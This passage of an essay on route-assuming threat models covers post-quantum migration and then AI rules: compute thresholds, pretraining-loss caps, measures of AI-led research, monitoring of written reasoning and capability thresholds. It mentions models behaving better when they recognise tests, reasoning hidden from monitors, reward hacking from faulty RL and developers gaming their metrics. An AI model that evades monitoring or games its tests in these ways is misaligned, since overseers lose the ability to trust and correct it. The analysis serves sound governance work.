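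The deadlines based on the clock may have been too late. On 3 December, NIST (2026) called for a faster switch. The agency had not changed its timetable by then, but Soghoian reports that it plans to publish an earlier one. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Migration does not help if the replacement is weak. Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK were all meant to resist quantum computers, and all three were vulnerable to ordinary ones. A company that had switched entirely from RSA to SIKE in early 2022 would have made its messages easier for attackers to read. Migration also cannot protect messages that somebody recorded before the switch. With signatures, a forger can keep using the old method for as long as any system accepts it.

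Hurrying also adds risks. When the lattice results came out, Ryan advised organisations already using the new standards to do nothing, because a mistake in rushing to change keys was more likely to expose their data than the lattice results were. But the NSA's warning a day later made speed more important for everyone still using the older systems.

One safeguard is to combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But a large advance in AI mathematics could break both, and that possibility pushes the figure closer to 10%. A common combination pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, ML-KEM may already provide nearly all the protection.

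CIRG therefore recommends more standards based on different kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient, and systems whose owners can replace a method quickly. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) gives similar advice. Planners can do this without knowing which method will fail or what kind of computer will break it, but they still need a sound replacement ready when a method fails.

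## AI threat models and rules that assume a route

A threat model describes how a harm could happen, and people use it to decide what to watch for and prevent. A homeowner who expects burglars to use the front door buys a better lock for it, which doesn't protect the windows. Planners who followed the qubit clock likewise focused on one expected route to breaking encryption, and governments and AI companies have made similar choices about dangerous AI.

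| Assumption | Indicator people watch | Measure that does not depend on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models need very large training runs | Training compute | Tests of what the finished model can do |
| Rapid self-improvement would show in a model's inputs or pretraining | Training compute or pretraining loss | How much AI research AI performs, and how fast capability rises |
| A model that means harm will reveal it in writing | The reasoning a model writes before it answers | What the model actually does |

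### Whether dangerous models need very large training runs

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (FLOP). A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or its number of business users. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

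California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher and has no such alternative. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold.

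California's lawmakers knew that the threshold might need to change. According to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, an earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust its scope. The final version only requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations each year. At the time, the obvious worry was that the law would cover too many companies. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected cheaper computing and rising investment to push more models over the threshold.

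Nicholas Caputo of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that frontier AI laws in the United States, the EU, Britain and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the path to more advanced AI, while companies were turning to reasoning models.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

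The disclosure covers "most" models, so there may be exceptions. Replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training costs of AI models, guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5. If he is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the law requires a transparency report before release only for frontier models, so it would not require one for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable that model was.

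### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Suppose that three years ago, reaching a dangerous capability took 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, while Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold. The table also shows how many chips a 90-day run would need if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training.

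| Years later | Operations needed, threefold gain | Chips | Operations needed, sixfold gain | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After three years, the compute needed for the same capability is well below both California's and Europe's thresholds. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets 2.1 years of threefold annual efficiency gains, or 1.3 years of sixfold annual gains, before it needs to be lowered again.

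The smallest numbers in the table are probably too low. Tom Davidson points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. Gains measured on the largest runs may therefore be smaller for someone trying to reproduce an old capability on a few hundred chips. A small group would also need to know the new methods, which companies increasingly keep secret.

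### The case for counting compute

An advantage of compute over any test of results is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. The number of operations is the number of chips, times the useful speed of each, times the length of the run. Running 10,000 of the chips above for 90 days comes to 3.1 × 10^25 operations, so a regulator could tell in advance that the model would cross Europe's threshold but not California's.

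Outsiders can also check compute to some extent. Few companies make the best chips, and tens of thousands of these chips fill large buildings that draw a lot of power. Checking becomes harder as the number of chips needed falls, since 150 chips are easy to hide. Intelligence agencies similarly assumed in the 1980s that an electromagnetic uranium enrichment plant in Iraq would be too big to miss.

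Some proposals for international agreements depend heavily on such checks. The LessWrong user backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for one of them, Plan A. Under Plan A, developers would publish their algorithmic discoveries. Its designers thought this would be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit those discoveries. If frontier models need less compute than the designers assumed, secret projects are easier and a pause can't last as long.

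Nesov answered that it depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match Anthropic's later models. These figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, monitoring might work for the strongest models for a few years.

A rule can also measure a company's total compute instead of the size of one training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, research to make AI more capable takes about two-thirds of a company's compute in normal times and 20% during an agreed slowdown, when the company uses more of its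 chips to serve customers.

This would catch a company that made progress through thousands of experiments and modest training runs, as Anthropic seems to have done. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. However, Dean and Larsen concede that a company could cheat their basic method, for example by renting chips elsewhere or labelling research as something else. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. They also admit that capabilities research is hard to define, since much safety research also makes AI more capable.

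Rules could instead regulate models by what they can do, regardless of how they were built. A legal threshold on a capability index such as Epoch AI's would treat a small, efficient model and a large, wasteful one alike if they had the same score. It would also have the problems of indices, including the lack of a natural unit, and it would apply only after training. A sensible compromise is to use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what their developers must do. The EU comes closer to this than California does. However, a low threshold covers many harmless models, which is the problem Orrick expected.

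### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Some of the people who most want to slow AI down worry that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might make progress too fast for people to oversee. According to Ben Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

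The size of training runs would be a poor warning sign for this. If AI researchers mainly find better algorithms, each run can produce a stronger model with no more compute than the last. Pretraining loss is a better measure because it falls when algorithms improve as well as when runs grow. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, who considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

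When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026, he proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. He thinks loss suits this purpose partly because it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and partly because developers can measure it before RL, when a model may first become risky to train.

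OpenAI staff told critics that Pachocki's idea was not yet a specific proposal. Pachocki himself listed several problems with it, including that loss is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Anthropic gives a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the figures are not comparable. David Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so a single uncorrected limit would stop Anthropic well before OpenAI. Using the same test text and correcting for tokenizers would mostly fix this.

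### Kaplan's objections

In reply, Kaplan accepts the goal but disputes loss as the measure. Because loss doesn't capture gains from RL, a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

He also thinks that developers could easily make their models' losses look worse than they are. They might change how training winds down, add other goals alongside predicting the next token, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. They could do this without deliberately cheating. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company under a limit has good reason to choose methods that raise the loss, and no commercial reason not to. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than these changes.

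The most important safety objection to a cap on pretraining is that it could push developers towards RL. They might take a smaller base model and train it much more heavily with RL, or even move some of the usual text prediction into the RL stage, where the cap would not apply. Kaplan considers this more dangerous because a model trained on a faulty reward learns to pursue high scores in ways nobody wanted. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and has linked some recent incidents to faulty ones.

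As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

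The audit also doesn't directly test his conclusion, because it compares larger and smaller base models, while his worry is about developers doing more RL on the same base. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL and compare their behaviour. The argument about incentives is stronger than the audit, because companies have already found that RL can raise capability a great deal while loss barely changes.

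In the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover conclude more favourably that even a simple cap on loss would be good, though less good than other ways to slow down. They agree that the cap is incomplete, because existing base models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then help build smarter ones under the cap.

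Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused discoveries piling up. Suppose companies stop lowering their losses for six months while their algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Their methods would then be √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient. At sixfold a year, they would be about 2.4 times as efficient. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief, could use all these methods at once. Larsen and colleagues still think a delay is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time did good. They would support a cap much more strongly if it also limited research into better algorithms.

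### Measuring how much AI research AI does

A forecaster who worries that AI will take over AI research can measure that directly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its research and development AI performs, how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures don't depend on whether progress comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or something new.

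The share of work that AI performs is harder to interpret than it looks. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

When s is 10, the project runs 1.8 times as fast if AI does half the work, 3.6 times as fast at 80%, and 6.9 times as fast at 95%. The last few percentage points affect the result most and are the easiest to get wrong. A company that counts lines of code will report a higher share than one that counts decisions about which experiments to run. The formula also leaves out the wait for experiments to finish, which AI may not shorten much.

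Capability indices offer a partial check on whether research has sped up, since faster research should eventually produce better models sooner. But a rise in an index doesn't reveal its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were still poor then. On this view, Anthropic's speed-up may also be an effect of reinforcement learning.

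More data could distinguish a one-off gain from RL, which should leave a steeper but straight line, from self-improvement, which should make the line keep bending upwards. A year of scores from a few models is too little. METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Loss doesn't resolve the question either. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of capability showed no speed-up to match the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

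Public scores also arrive late, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. In November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its version of the Epoch index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. That gap equals about six months of progress at the company's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, or about three months at twice that rate. An outsider who relies on released models could therefore miss the start of a rapid acceleration.

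Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding the other measures, including a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and AI's share of research. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would test the unreleased models. These evaluators are more important for measures of AI-led research than for most others, because the numbers come from a company that may have reason to want them high or low.

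### Whether warning signs will appear in readable reasoning

Developers, usually with the help of other AI systems, read the steps that reasoning models write before answering to look for signs of deception or plans to do harm. This has been a valuable source of warnings, but it assumes a particular route, because it works only if a model needs to write down the important parts of its reasoning and the text reflects what the model is doing.

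Neither condition is certain to last. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing models to become less reliable as loss falls. His example of a milestone for lifting a limit is a successor to monitoring written reasoning. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more without writing their steps down, but he hopes they will also make better monitors.

A clear written plan to cause harm is strong evidence, but finding none is reassuring only if the check would usually catch a harmful model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is doing something harmful. If its reasoning would reveal this 90% of the time, and never gives a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If its reasoning would reveal it 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. A developer who still assumes a 90% detection rate after it has fallen to 30% will be badly overconfident. American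 analysts had a similar problem in 1964, when they were reassured about China's bomb by a lack of progress at one reactor.

A developer can monitor an AI agent without relying on its explanations by recording which files it opens, which commands it runs and what it sends to other computers. The developer can also require a person's approval for some actions. But it may be too late to stop a harmful action once it appears in a log, and a plan made up of many innocent-looking steps is hard to recognise. Tests that give a model an opportunity to misbehave can provide earlier warning if the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Readable reasoning is worth keeping while it remains useful for monitoring, alongside measures that don't depend on it.

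### Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

The leading AI companies already base some rules on measured results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each introduced a safety framework in 2023 or 2024 built around capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability that would make serious harm much more likely, such as giving a person with little training substantial help to make a biological weapon. Each company tests its models for these abilities. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, and often better protection against theft.

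SB 53 gives such frameworks some legal force. The National Law Review notes that large developers must publish one, explain how they assess risk thresholds, and update it at least once a year. The law lets the companies choose the thresholds. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that companies have much of the expertise and governments can check their claims. The weakness is that compute still determines which companies must publish a framework.

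Capability thresholds avoid most of the problems with compute and loss because they apply whether a model improved through pretraining, RL or a method nobody has thought of. They have three other weaknesses.

Rules based on measured abilities trigger late. A company can confirm that a model has an ability only once the model exists, and by then its staff may be using it. Companies also test only at intervals. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, they grow 3.2-fold in six months, so a company that tests twice a year could find that a model is already far beyond the threshold. Companies try to allow for this by setting the threshold below the dangerous level, but they have to guess how far below.

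Rules based on measured results depend on good testing. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the model may be unable to provide it, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. A 2024 post called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* complained that Britain's AI safety institute had apparently received only shallow access to that model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Evaluators with little time might miss abilities that users would find with much more time and later techniques. Embedding evaluators in the companies should help, though they can't test for a danger that nobody has imagined.

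The third weakness is that a threshold doesn't show where to intervene. Suppose a test shows that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer could train the model to refuse requests to find such flaws, sell it only to vetted customers, or give it to the software's makers first so they can fix the flaws. To choose between these options, the developer needs a threat model that includes a route, meaning some idea of who would misuse the model and how.

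### Warning and prevention

In AI, measuring results can give warning of danger from any source, but a rule to prevent harm usually has to act on something specific, so it depends on an assumption about how the harm would happen. Similarly, a smoke alarm goes off whatever started the fire, but preventing fires means dealing with particular things such as wiring, stoves and candles.

| Preventive rule | What has to be true for it to work |
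|---|---|
| Cap on the compute in one training run | Dangerous models need large runs |
| Cap on pretraining loss | RL can't make up for a weaker base model |
| Cap on compute for research | Progress needs many large experiments |
| Delay before a company uses a new model in its own research | The main danger is self-improvement inside companies that follow the rule |
| Protection of model files against theft | Attackers would find it harder to build an equivalent model |

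A rule that depends on a route can still be useful, because most of the assumptions in the table are at least partly true and several imperfect rules can cover one another's gaps. For example, a cap on research compute would limit the experiments that a company under a loss cap might otherwise use to improve its RL. The danger is in treating one rule as complete and assuming safety when its indicator shows no warning.

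Some preventive measures work against many routes because they strengthen the target instead of restricting the attacker. Fixing a flaw in software protects it from human attackers and any kind of AI. Similarly, being able to replace an encryption method quickly helps against both quantum computers and new mathematics. Such measures are harder to find for AI self-improvement, which has no single target to protect.

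A preventive slowdown also needs a rule for when to end it. Zach Stein-Perlman objected to the proposal for common limits partly because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. Developers can use a capability score to decide when to slow down, but they need evidence about the safeguards themselves to decide when those are good enough. Pachocki suggested a successor to reading models' reasoning as a milestone, but none exists yet.
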